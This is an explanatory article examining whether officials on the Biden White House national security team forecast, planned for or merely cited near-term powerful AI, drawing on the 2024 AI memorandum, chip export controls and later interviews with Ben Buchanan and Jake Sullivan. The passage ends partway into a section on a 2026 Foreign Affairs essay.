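# Belief in near-term powerful AI within the Biden White House national security team, 2023–2025

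## The officials, the terms and the disputed question

Between 2023 and January 2025, several of President Joe Biden's national security officials came to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human mental work might arrive within a few years. Over the same period, the administration wrote its main national security strategy for AI, tightened its limits on exports of AI chips and tried to speed up data centre construction. The former officials disagree with their critics, and with one another, about how far this belief explains the policies.

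### The officials

A US president chairs the National Security Council (NSC) and uses it to decide questions of security and foreign policy with senior advisers and cabinet members. Biden's White House also described the council as the president's main means of coordinating those policies across federal agencies. The national security adviser runs the White House staff that does most of this coordination. The adviser advises the president directly but does not run a department, so an adviser who wants to limit chip exports, for example, needs the Commerce Department to write the rule.

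The adviser also answers few questions in public. Congress funds the council but does not routinely take testimony from the adviser or the staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. Most security posts inside the White House also need no Senate approval. One argument for keeping it that way, the service reports, is that a president is entitled to confidential advice from close staff. As a result, historians of this episode have little testimony in which a committee pressed the White House staff on what they expected of AI.

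Jake Sullivan was national security adviser throughout Biden's term, from January 2021 to January 2025, according to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, *Jake Sullivan*. Tarun Chhabra led the national security staff's work on technology. An undated speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Tarun Chhabra*, lists him as senior director for technology and national security. He later became deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* dates his work on AI, semiconductors and competition with China to 2021–2025.

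Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, joined the White House in 2021 as the NSC's director for technology and national security. The Washington AI Network's *Exclusive interview* (2024) dates his appointment as special adviser for AI to June 2023, and Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) says he held that post until January 2025. Saif Khan was also a director for technology and national security at the NSC. He then moved to the Commerce Department as counselor to the secretary for critical and emerging technologies and became the secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. *Saif Khan*, his biography at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists these posts without dates.

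Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan had all worked at Georgetown before they entered the administration, Chhabra and Buchanan as senior fellows at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They were colleagues who had read the same research and argued with the same people, so agreement among their accounts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

Two other senior White House officials worked on AI. Anne Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology from January 2021 to 2025 and, according to her Hoover Institution biography, had primary responsibility for national policy on cyber warfare. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, worked outside the NSC. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* credits him with leading Biden's executive order on AI and securing voluntary safety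 commitments from the leading AI companies. Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules for chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Gina M. Raimondo* dates her term as secretary from 3 March 2021 to 20 January 2025.

### The terms and the sequence of events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do. Several of the officials disliked the term. "Powerful AI" is a broader term that covers AI at or near AGI, as well as less capable AI that could still transform the economy and national security. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people in every area and may be able to improve itself. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train and run an AI model. It comes from specialised chips, which is why so much of the AI policy of these years concerned chips.

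A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI defines it as a general-purpose system whose results on public benchmarks or similar tests come close to the best of the day. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes this definition and contrasts frontier models with the more specialised AI of the preceding decade, such as face recognition and recommendation engines. A model qualifies by comparison with its rivals, so there will be frontier models however much or little AI can do. A government can therefore care a great deal about frontier models without holding any view on AGI, and readers who treat the two terms as interchangeable will read a belief in AGI into documents that never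 state one.

In October 2022 the administration restricted exports to China of the semiconductor technology behind advanced AI, shortly before the public excitement that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the next month. Buchanan became special adviser in June 2023, and the leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that summer. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required officials to write a national security memorandum on the subject. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI safety. On 24 October 2024 the White House released the memorandum, and Sullivan presented it in a speech at the National Defense University. In January 2025, days before Biden's term ended on the 20th, the administration issued a worldwide rule on exports of AI chips and model weights (the diffusion rule) and an order on data centres and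 their power supply.

### Forecast, planning assumption or justification

A forecast is a statement that something will probably happen by a given time. If a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent, a dry day counts against its forecast. A planning assumption is a possibility that policy must be ready for, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. A family that insures its house against fire does not expect one, and a year without a fire does not make the insurance a mistake. A public justification is the reason a decision-maker gives to other people, which may be true without being the reason for the decision. For example, a town council might correctly tell residents that a new bypass will get ambulances to the hospital faster, even though the councillors voted for it to help local shops.

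The Biden administration may have had reasons for the October 2022 chip controls beyond those it published. The written justification dealt with China's military and weapons of mass destruction, which some allies found an incomplete justification for reversing 25 years of American trade and technology policy. CSIS argues that the 2024 memorandum revealed a larger and mostly unstated reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. Even if CSIS is right, officials were not necessarily thinking of AGI in 2022, because better cyber operations and intelligence analysis would be reason enough for a government to want a lead in frontier models.

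The disputed question is whether the team treated near-term powerful AI as a forecast, a planning assumption or a justification for its policies. Buchanan has said since leaving office that he expected it within a few years, which would make it a forecast. Sullivan's account is closer to a planning assumption, since he says he treated it as a distinct possibility. Critics say the belief was unfounded, or that it made no difference because the same policies would have followed without it.

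A slow decade for AI would discredit the policies if they rested on a forecast. If they rested on a planning assumption, they should be judged on whether the possibility was serious enough to justify the cost of preparing for it, and critics have to argue about costs as well as dates. The critics' two complaints should also be assessed separately, because a forecast's soundness doesn't determine whether it influences policy. Some officials may have been acting on a forecast and others on a planning assumption. An official could also privately expect AGI by 2028 and still help write a policy that only asked agencies to be ready for it.

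### The evidence and its weaknesses

Documents from the time are the best evidence of what the team assumed, followed by statements officials made in office and then by their recollections after leaving. They rank in this order because the events of 2025 and 2026 could not have influenced a text from October 2024. Unfortunately, the more reliable sources tend to be less frank, so recollections reveal the most about what any individual believed and documents the least.

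The memorandum is weak evidence of when individual officials expected AGI to arrive, because it had to work for several audiences. Officials worked on it for about a year, and in June 2024 Maher Bitar, a deputy assistant to the president on the NSC staff, said it would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that a portion would remain classified. CSIS identifies the four main audiences as federal agencies, American AI companies, allies and adversaries. Officials may have had a date in mind even if the text contains none, and some who approved the draft may not have believed every dramatic sentence in it.

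Statements made in office have a different weakness, because the speaker represents the president and usually has a policy to promote. On the eve of the memorandum's release, two officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition that the press call them only "senior administration officials". In the White House transcript, one of them describes the premise of the administration's approach, which is that frontier AI is "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". This is a strong claim about AI's importance, but it includes no date or comparison with human ability, so it fits all three answers equally well. The reporters asked about autonomous weapons, the voluntary commitments, error rates and privacy, and export controls, but not about how capable the officials thought AI would become, or how soon. Statements with a name attached are more useful, such as Buchanan's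 public conversation at the think tank on 9 December 2024, which is transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

The officials speak most plainly about what they expected in their later recollections, which need careful reading mainly because of hindsight. People tend to remember their old expectations as closer to the outcome than they were. AI has advanced very fast since January 2025, so officials who misremember probably recall more confidence than they had. Interviewers can add to this effect. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with moving early on export controls "before the rest of the world grasped what was coming", a description written with the outcome already in mind.

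Former officials also have reputations and careers to protect. A hostile commentary, Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, portrays them as waiting for a chance to write national policy again and insisting meanwhile that they had it right. Its tone is partisan, but the incentive it describes is real. Some of them now also have a professional interest in AI. Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic, which builds frontier models, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), and Neuberger is a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Columbia SIPA's *Anne Neuberger*. Their recollections are still useful because there is currently little other evidence of private conversations. A recollection deserves more weight when a document from the time supports it, or when it is awkward for the person telling it.

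### When the White House files open

The administration's own papers could settle much of the argument. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property but closes them to public requests for five years after the president leaves office. Biden's records open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act on 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the library may release some sooner.

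Sullivan's files probably won't be available to read that winter, because the date only marks when people may start requesting them. CBS News has reported an account from inside the archives that thousands of requests pile up almost as soon as the five years end. The Obama administration's records give an idea of the pace. The National Archives began accepting requests for them in January 2022, and four years later it wrote to the White House that it planned to open 96 emails from Biden's time as vice president (National Archives, 2026). Archivists had checked those emails against six categories of restricted material, including confidential communications that request or submit advice. A note to Sullivan on how soon AGI might arrive would fall into that category and might well be classified too.

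On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the act is unconstitutional. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that sued over the opinion, says it threatens access to the records of past administrations as well as the current one. Judge John Bates ruled against the government in a case that NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) describes. CBS News reported that his order requires the NSC, among others, to comply with the act from 26 May 2026.

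The Trump administration argues that compulsory record-keeping could stop advisers from speaking honestly to a president. If so, the frankest conversations in the Biden White House may never have been written down. Twenty-five former senior security officials, including Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, told the appeals court that in their experience record-keeping does not have this effect, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). If they are right, the Biden files should contain some frank views about AI. The appeals court heard the case on 16 October 2026, and Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, reported that the judges strongly challenged the government's argument.

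## Ben Buchanan's claim that powerful AI was expected within years

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after he left the White House, Ben Buchanan told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI systems were coming, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". Buchanan based this on trends he had seen in office. The interview is the main evidence that anyone on Biden's team forecast such systems, rather than just assuming them for planning purposes.

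### What Buchanan said and what Klein said

Buchanan told Klein that he did not love the term AGI but thought it would apply within the next couple of years. When Klein asked what the systems would be capable of, Buchanan gave the usual definition of AGI but doubted that any system would quite meet it in the next four years or so. He expected something similar, with very broad systems that would outdo people at some kinds of mental work. Klein suggested that these systems could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Buchanan agreed that they could, at least in key parts of those jobs.

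These answers are not quite consistent, because if AGI is the right word for the systems of 2027, there should be no doubt in 2029 about whether AI meets the full definition. The most natural reading is that Buchanan used the term loosely the first time and strictly the second. On that reading, he forecast powerful AI by the end of Trump's term, on 20 January 2029, but left open whether it would be AGI in the strict sense. Software that did most of a junior analyst's work but still needed a person to plan the project would probably satisfy his forecast, though it would not meet the definition of AGI.

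Buchanan made his forecast on a podcast and gave no probability for "quite likely", which could mean 60 per cent or 90. American intelligence analysts, by contrast, write under a directive that defines "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. His forecast has a deadline, but there is no agreed test of whether it has come true.

Klein made the more dramatic claims in the episode, including that AGI was two to three years away. He was summarizing what person after person from the AI companies and government had been telling him, and many of them had previously expected it to take between five and 15 years. In the episode description for New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein attributes the short timetable to people who work in AI labs, researchers who follow those labs, and former White House officials. Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted Klein,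 but he did not agree with the whole summary. The people Klein was summarizing meant AI that could beat people at almost any cognitive task, and Buchanan doubted anyone would reach that standard in four years. Quoting the two together therefore makes Buchanan's forecast seem more ambitious than it was.

The title is also a problem because "the government" in March 2025 was Trump's, and Buchanan had no part in it. He could report what he had believed and what Biden's staff had tried to do, but not what the current government knew. Some readers still took the title literally. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, a summary for business readers, says Buchanan claimed that the government is actively preparing for AGI. But he described an effort by the previous administration to prepare the government and the country for very capable systems.

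### The case for taking the forecast seriously

Buchanan himself raised the common suspicion that predictions of AGI are advertising by companies that need investors, and answered that he had seen the trend lines while he had no corporate position. These were mainly the scaling laws, the measured link between computing power and performance. Klein invited Buchanan because he had no connection to an AI lab and had been at the centre of the government's work on AI.

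Buchanan's forecast also deserves a hearing because he had been right about the direction of AI for the previous four years. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses he believed but could not prove to anyone. He thought AI would change cyber operations and competition with China, and would keep improving as companies applied more computing power. These hypotheses looked much better supported by 2025. He and his colleagues had also acted on them early by pushing for the October 2022 chip controls.

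However, none of those hypotheses included a date for AGI. Buchanan needed a further assumption, about how better models turn into systems that can do whole jobs, to get from "AI will keep improving with computing power" to "AI will do a large share of cognitive work by 2029". His good record on the first claim is only modest evidence for the second. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published a reply to the interview, thinks this kind of extrapolation is unsound.

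Buchanan's independence from the AI companies is real but limited. By the end of 2025 he was advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, as he disclosed to ChinaTalk and in print. That doesn't undermine what he said in March, when Klein described him as unconnected to any lab. According to the publisher's description, *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), his book with the former NSC official Tantum Collins, includes scenes in which AI chief executives privately warn officials about their own creations. If those warnings shaped what officials expected, the White House got some of its evidence from the companies. Outsiders could check the public benchmarks but could not easily check what a chief executive said about a model still in training.

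The date of the interview makes hindsight much less of a worry than it is with Buchanan's later recollections, but the interview doesn't establish when he first held the view. He has dated his conviction that AI would matter for international affairs, and that computing power was the key to it, to between 2018 and 2020. He has not dated his expectation of AGI-like systems. If he formed it in 2023, it could have influenced everything the administration wrote about AI from the October 2023 executive order onwards, but if he formed it in the winter of 2024–25, it came too late for the memorandum.

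Buchanan still held this view at the end of 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview he saw no sign of AI progress slowing and thought that it was, if anything, accelerating. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to do matrix multiplication, the arithmetic at the core of AI training. He called it the best evidence so far of AI helping to build the next generation of AI, and gave the improvement as 23 per cent. That was the gain in speed for one piece of software used to train Google's Gemini models. Google put the resulting saving in total training time at about 1 per cent, so AlphaEvolve did speed up AI development, but the effect in 2025 was small.

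### Who Buchanan meant by "we"

Buchanan tends to say "we" when he talks about the Biden years, and the size of the group varies. At its narrowest, it means a few technology specialists. He told ChinaTalk that a small group came to the White House in 2021 with convictions about the importance of computing power, and he named Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Collins, another NSC official called Chris McGuire, and himself. Someone could be certain that computing power would decide who led in AI and still think that AGI was thirty years away, so this is not a list of people who expected AGI, although it is sometimes taken as one.

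Above them were Jake Sullivan and the senior White House staff. Buchanan says Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" at a time when the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the White House's attention. Sullivan could have given capable staff that freedom without sharing their forecast. Buchanan thinks he became special adviser less for the depth of his technical knowledge than for his ability to explain AI to leaders with many other responsibilities, and he mentions Biden, Sullivan and Bruce Reed. So the most senior people in the White House probably heard his view of where AI was going, but they may not have adopted it, and Sullivan's own account differs from Buchanan's.

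The claim has the least support when applied to the government as a whole. Buchanan recalls that when he made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that the professor had worked out the theory, but that their work there was practice. He also told ChinaTalk that for nearly all his time at the White House, staff could not use the new AI models on government computers, even on unclassified networks. Security and procurement rules may explain that, but a government that knew AGI was a few years away would presumably have found a way to give its officials access.

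No intelligence agency appears to have published a formal assessment, with a stated level of confidence, that AGI would arrive before 2029. Such an assessment would show that the belief had spread well beyond a few advisers, but Buchanan cited trend lines, not an agency's judgement. A classified one could exist, although his description of the agencies makes that less likely. He called the government's ability to understand emerging technology "nascent" and thought the intelligence community needed a change as large as the one that followed the first spy satellites. He did praise individual leaders who understood the challenge, including Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and David Cohen at the CIA, but understanding that spies will need new methods is not the same as forecasting AGI by a particular year.

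The interview is therefore good evidence of what one well-placed adviser believed. It is weaker evidence about the few specialists around him, and little evidence about the rest of the government.

### Klein's objection and the "foundation" reply

Klein agreed with Buchanan that the technology was close, but complained that the policies looked far too small for that belief. He said policy conversations about AI begin with the idea that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will arrive in two or three years, then become hazy when anyone asks what to do. By Buchanan's own account, the administration had done very little to hold AI back. "Everything is voluntary," Klein said, apart from a request that companies share safety data. He asked whether the policy debate was about anything at all, and invited Buchanan to reconcile the calm tone of their conversation with its premise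 that such a technology was so close.

This is slightly wrong on one detail, because companies had to share their safety data. The administration used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make them hand over their test results. But the correction hardly weakens Klein's point. Buchanan has said that one chief executive estimated compliance would take about one employee-day per year. He offers this as proof that the rule was reasonable, which it was, but it also shows how little the government demanded of the companies it thought were building something close to AGI.

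Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. He said that if AI was even half as big as Buchanan seemed to think, it would be "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets ever", and that somebody in the White House must have thought about it. According to Marketing AI Institute, Buchanan had few concrete answers. Ten days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee raised much the same problem in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025). Lee wrote that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it was unclear what that meant.

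Buchanan replied that the team had been preparing for whoever came next. "We were building a foundation for something that was coming," he told Klein, and said it would not arrive while they were in office. He also asked for some intellectual humility. He argued that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts, so it is entirely consistent to expect a transformative technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Chip controls were an exception because they were worth having early whatever happened, and they gained time. Institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, would help the next team, from either party, manage the technology.

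The argument about humility is sound but incomplete. In January 2020, an epidemiologist could have been fairly sure that a pandemic was coming without knowing whether closing schools would help. She would have been right not to close them yet, but she would also have ordered tests, because tests take time to make and are useful in almost any pandemic. It is fair to ask Buchanan whether the administration made similar preparations for AI.

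The Biden administration's national security policy was mostly consistent with the forecast. The administration restricted chips, created an institute to test models, and ordered defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI. Buchanan also recalls that agencies hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to improve their AI capacity. The administration had much less to show on employment. Buchanan's later role involved working with the chief of staff's office and the domestic side of the White House, where he says he had more control, so the split between security and labour policy doesn't fully explain this. If White House officials had widely expected AGI-like systems by 2029, somebody should have been working on a serious plan for the workers those systems would displace. Buchanan gave Klein a thin answer on this, which is one of the better reasons to think the forecast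 was not widely shared.

Another defence of the small policies is that they reflected the process of government more than the officials' beliefs, since several departments had to approve the rules. Buchanan says that he was always "maximalist" on export controls. He would have liked to use an American rule that also covers foreign-made products to stop sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, without waiting to negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, about two years earlier than the government did.

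This defence works for chips but not for the policies Klein had in mind. When ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked what he would have done with far more freedom to act, Buchanan talked about moving faster against China. Asked what the federal government could do if it made a serious effort, he talked about getting the military and the spy agencies to adopt AI. On domestic regulation, he stood by the rules on safety tests and hesitated to go much beyond core risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. So departmental resistance doesn't explain why the administration asked so little of AI companies, since Buchanan himself didn't want to ask for much more.

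### How much of the foundation lasted

This foundation would only be useful if Biden's successors built on it, but most of it consisted of executive action, which the next president could undo alone. Trump repealed the requirement to share safety tests. The timing was also poor, since the memorandum came out 12 days before the 2024 election and Biden signed the order on data centres in his last week in office. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the memorandum gave agencies a lot of direction, "and then we were all out by January", and he did not know what had become of it.

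*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an essay in the November/December 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, gives the fullest account of what survived. Trump had not repealed the memorandum when they wrote, but they thought his administration had made little progress on it and had forced out some of the senior experts needed to carry it out. Many of the AI specialists whom Biden's agencies had hired had also left. But the AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models with the companies' agreement and had a prominent place in Trump's AI Action Plan. The new administration cut off China's access to some newer chips in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

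Buchanan and Collins are not neutral judges of the people who replaced them, and there is some testimony on the other side. A speaker at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025 said that "Tarun and Ben and others" had done foundational work on AI adoption in national security and that the current administration was building on it. The speaker was on first-name terms with the people being praised, so this account isn't independent either. The two accounts suggest that parts of the structure lasted where the new administration had its own use for them. That is a reasonable result for four years' work, but a weak one for a plan based on the expectation that the next team would have to deal with something enormous.

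There is also a tension between the reply and the belief it defends. Buchanan's best argument for the chip controls is that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The administration justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he maintains that everything it said in doing so was true. But if the policies were right whether or not powerful AI was near, Klein could reply that the belief changed nothing, which is close to what some critics say. Buchanan can answer that the forecast affected how fast and how hard he pushed, even where it did not affect the direction, and this is consistent with his wish to have done more, sooner. Outsiders would find that difficult to verify, because an official who strongly feared China would have pushed just as hard.

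### The bargain with the companies

Buchanan and Collins wrote their essay after the Klein interview, so it can show what policies Buchanan's forecast leads to when he has time to think. They don't use the term AGI or say when AI might match people at most work. They describe a technology that is moving quickly along an unpredictable path and already beats scientists with doctorates on difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They warn that officials will have to make major decisions on "exceptionally tight timelines". Their most specific near-term figure is that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The figure comes from Anthropic, and they disclose Buchanan's work for the company in the next sentence. As an AI developer, Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, which is a reason to check the number but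 not to dismiss it.

The proposed bargain rests on the view that private money has carried American AI a long way but can't supply everything it needs next. Companies can pay for power stations and recruit abroad, but they don't control permits, visas, or the rules that delay connection to the grid. They are primarily responsible for protecting their model weights, but they lack the government's knowledge of foreign spies. Under the bargain, Washington would make it easier to build energy infrastructure, admit more foreign scientists, and give companies intelligence about hacking attempts and advice on vetting staff.

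In return, the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use frontier models, and would work to ensure that AI does not undermine democracy. Those with national security contracts would have to meet strict security standards, as other defence contractors do. Companies, not citizens, would pay for the new power supply. The authors also want developers to do more voluntary safety testing with the government. Their model is the nineteenth-century American railways, which private firms mostly planned and built while the government organised permits and set safety rules for things like air brakes and coupling cars. They explicitly reject the strict state control under which nuclear weapons were developed.

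The essay goes further than what Buchanan defended to Klein and is more specific about what each side would owe the other, but it still doesn't fully answer the objection. A reader who thought AGI was decades away could support nearly every item, since cheap power, talented immigrants and protection from espionage are good for any advanced industry. The proposals that would make sense only if AI became very powerful are all conditional. If a single user could cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation, even if that slowed innovation. If AI automated a large share of human work, the government might have to spend heavily on retraining or help to restructure the economy. The essay does address the labour question that Buchanan struggled with in March, but it gives no threshold for starting either response and no estimate of how likely each case is.

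Buchanan and Collins justify this by saying that closer cooperation would teach officials enough to make those choices well when the time came. This is the humility argument again, with the same strength and weakness. It would be imprudent to design a national retraining scheme for jobs that AI might not take. But in Buchanan's own experience, the chip controls took from 2021 to October 2022 to get through the government, with a small and determined group pushing them. If very capable systems were likely by January 2029, a government that waited for clear evidence of mass unemployment before planning could easily finish too late. His forecast is therefore a reason for more advance preparation than he and Collins propose.

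Their book, *The Bitter Struggle*, is presented much more boldly. It is listed with the subtitle "Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World", and the publisher set its release for 10 November 2026. The description opens with the claim that humanity "may soon" create AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. This goes beyond the strict definition that Buchanan doubted in March 2025, though it omits the date and softens "quite likely" to "may". Publishers write such copy to sell books, so it is poor evidence that he has changed his forecast. The interview remains the better guide to what he expected when he left office.

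## Jake Sullivan's view that powerful AI was a possibility to plan for

Jake Sullivan gave a more cautious account than Buchanan. In his main public statements on AI between October 2024 and October 2026, he said the government had to be ready in case powerful AI came soon, but he never said it would probably arrive by a particular date. He first set out this position while still in office.

### The October 2024 speech

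Sullivan presented the memorandum to military officers and officials at the National Defense University. He said AI differed from earlier technologies, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, in the speed of its development, the uncertainty about its direction, and the leading role of private companies.

Sullivan used protein research to illustrate the speed of AI progress. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes spending years on a single one. By 2022 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Sullivan asked the audience to imagine the same pace in rocketry or stealth technology, and warned that an AI application could look fundamentally different within six weeks.

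Sullivan said he had spent four years asking scientists, company heads and civil society groups what to expect next from AI, and that their answers ranged widely. At one end, experts thought AI would keep improving exponentially, with each advance helping to produce the next, and that this could happen "well within this decade". At the other, they thought progress had levelled off or soon would, or would at least slow considerably. This second group still expected AI to matter, but mainly as people slowly applied what already existed.

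Sullivan didn't say which group he agreed with, but he clearly stated a planning assumption. He called the uncertainty unprecedented and said his job was to make sure the government was "ready for every scenario along the spectrum", whether in 2025, 2027, 2030 or later.

The policies he then described fit that position fairly well. He wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI much faster, which would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving, because they were not fully using the systems already available to them. He also wanted more intelligence work against foreign theft of AI technology, which would be most valuable if progress was rapid and the next model was worth far more than the last. And he promised regular updates to the rules on how agencies use AI, in case unforeseen capabilities emerged. An official sure of either end of the spectrum would have had less reason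 to want all three policies.

The speech is strong evidence of the position the administration was willing to defend, but weaker evidence of what Sullivan himself expected, because a careful official would talk this way in public whatever he thought in private. If he had told a room of officers that AGI was three years away, he would have made headlines, and he would have looked foolish if it didn't arrive. The speech does show that he was making the planning argument before he left office, so he didn't invent it afterwards to explain his record.

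### The January 2025 briefing

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden's term ended, a reporter asked Sullivan what he considered the greatest geopolitical threat facing the United States. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), Sullivan mentioned possible Chinese aggression and the continuing challenge from Russia, but he believed that "the most consequential thing happening in the world right now" was the speed and scale with which AI was going to transform it. He said the United States had to stay ahead and shape the rules, or AI would work against the country.

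This answer is limited evidence of Sullivan's view of powerful AI. He was asked about threats but answered about consequences, and the danger he described was that China would determine the future of AI. He gave no date and did not compare AI with human ability, and no reporter asked him to do either. The one follow-up question on AI was about systems that misidentify people of colour. In his opening statement that day, he had listed the Houthis, ISIS, North Korea and Chinese cyberattacks as continuing dangers, without mentioning AI. He had also just defended the administration's new rule on chip exports, so he had a policy to promote.

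Even so, he could have chosen any subject for what he expected to be his last appearance at that podium, and he chose AI over Russia. That is good evidence that he thought the stakes were enormous, although he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) later that week that he was not "an AI doomer". It is very weak evidence of when he expected powerful AI to arrive.

### The August 2025 interview

Sullivan was much more direct about timing after he left office. In August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz asked him how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how firmly he believed that AGI was coming soon. Sullivan replied that transformative AI within the next couple of years was "a distinct possibility". He said he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser and thought governments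 had to make policy on that basis, and he used the phrase "planning assumption". But he did not believe that it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 "or even 2030". He said some very smart people thought it was coming fast, while others thought that several things had to happen first and might take a long time.

Sullivan said that powerful AI was not inevitable, but a person who thought there was a 90 per cent chance of it by 2030 could say the same. "Distinct possibility" is hard to reconcile with a chance of 2 or 3 per cent, but it would suit almost any figure from 10 per cent upwards. Sullivan also mentioned AGI, powerful AI and artificial superintelligence in the same phrase, so it isn't clear which of them he thought distinctly possible.

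Sullivan talks about a war over Taiwan in nearly the same way as he talks about powerful AI. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that nobody could rule out a major Chinese invasion, that he did not think one was inevitable, and that the government had to prepare for every option. Security officials routinely plan for dangers that are possible but not inevitable, which makes it more believable that Sullivan thought about AI in the same way. However, he also said he had thought a blockade or some other step short of invasion was more likely, while he has never said which end of the AI spectrum he thinks is more likely.

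Labenz also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more AI research, and superintelligence follows within a few years. Sullivan had read it, shared it widely and called people to ask how right it was. Many technologists told him it was totally credible, while others said it was less so. He told Labenz he was not denying it could happen in 2027.

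This shows that Sullivan deals with an extreme forecast by asking several experts who disagree, though it isn't evidence about the Biden years because the scenario came out after he had left office. He says he did the same in office, meeting investors, academics, technologists who were sceptical about AI, and the leaders of all the frontier AI labs. Demonstrations of language models also made an impression on him early in his time as adviser, because seeing a capability was different from hearing about it.

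Sullivan admitted that he had used AI tools much less in office than he did by 2025, when he thought "avid" would understate his use. The admission is slightly embarrassing, which is a reason to believe it. If he had little experience with the models, his expectations must have depended heavily on the judgement of other people, who disagreed with each other.

Sullivan's advice on regulation shows how he would plan for powerful AI without a firm forecast. He wanted Congress and the executive branch to prepare rules, standards and other tools, then decide whether and when to use them as the technology developed. When Labenz asked him on The Cognitive Revolution whether the United States and China should both give up trying to achieve strategic dominance through AI, Sullivan said it was "just too soon to tell" what the world would look like, and that he would rather keep some ambiguity than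 make a declaration either way.

### Why existential questions came last

Sullivan told Labenz that he thinks in "quite linear and concrete terms" and divides AI policy into security, economics, society and existential questions. On security, he worries about terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about rival countries gaining new kinds of weapons. On economics, he weighs job losses and the concentration of wealth against higher productivity. On society, he weighs misinformation and loneliness against the prospect of a teacher and a doctor for everyone. He put existential questions last, such as whether superintelligence would bring ruin or paradise, because he found them "too imponderable at the moment".

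He insisted that he took these questions seriously, but he felt less equipped to answer them. He also argued that governments should work on nearer problems first, because they would develop skills and policy tools that would help them with the harder ones.

Labenz pointed out that this argument depends on how much time there is. If an AI company might set off runaway AI improvement within two or three years, a government that began with the easier problems might never reach the hardest ones. Sullivan replied that even if the world was heading that way, concrete work on particular risks was still the best preparation.

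Sullivan is partly right. An agency that has learned to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon already has many of the staff and contacts it would need to test whether a model resists human control. But other decisions have no easier version to practise on. For example, a government needs to know who could order a company to stop training a dangerous model, and it won't learn that from working on misinformation policy. As Labenz said in his introduction, ordinary policy tools are of little use in the most extreme cases, where good leadership might matter most. Sullivan had promised in 2024 to be ready for the entire spectrum, but ten months later he still had few specific proposals for its extreme end.

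He seems to have known this. After the recording, he told Labenz that people who worry about AI should describe the scenarios they fear in as much concrete detail as possible, so officials would have clear threats to plan against.

### The eight worlds

In January 2026, Sullivan published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argued that Washington needed a way to make choices under uncertainty more than it needed another prediction. They asked three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

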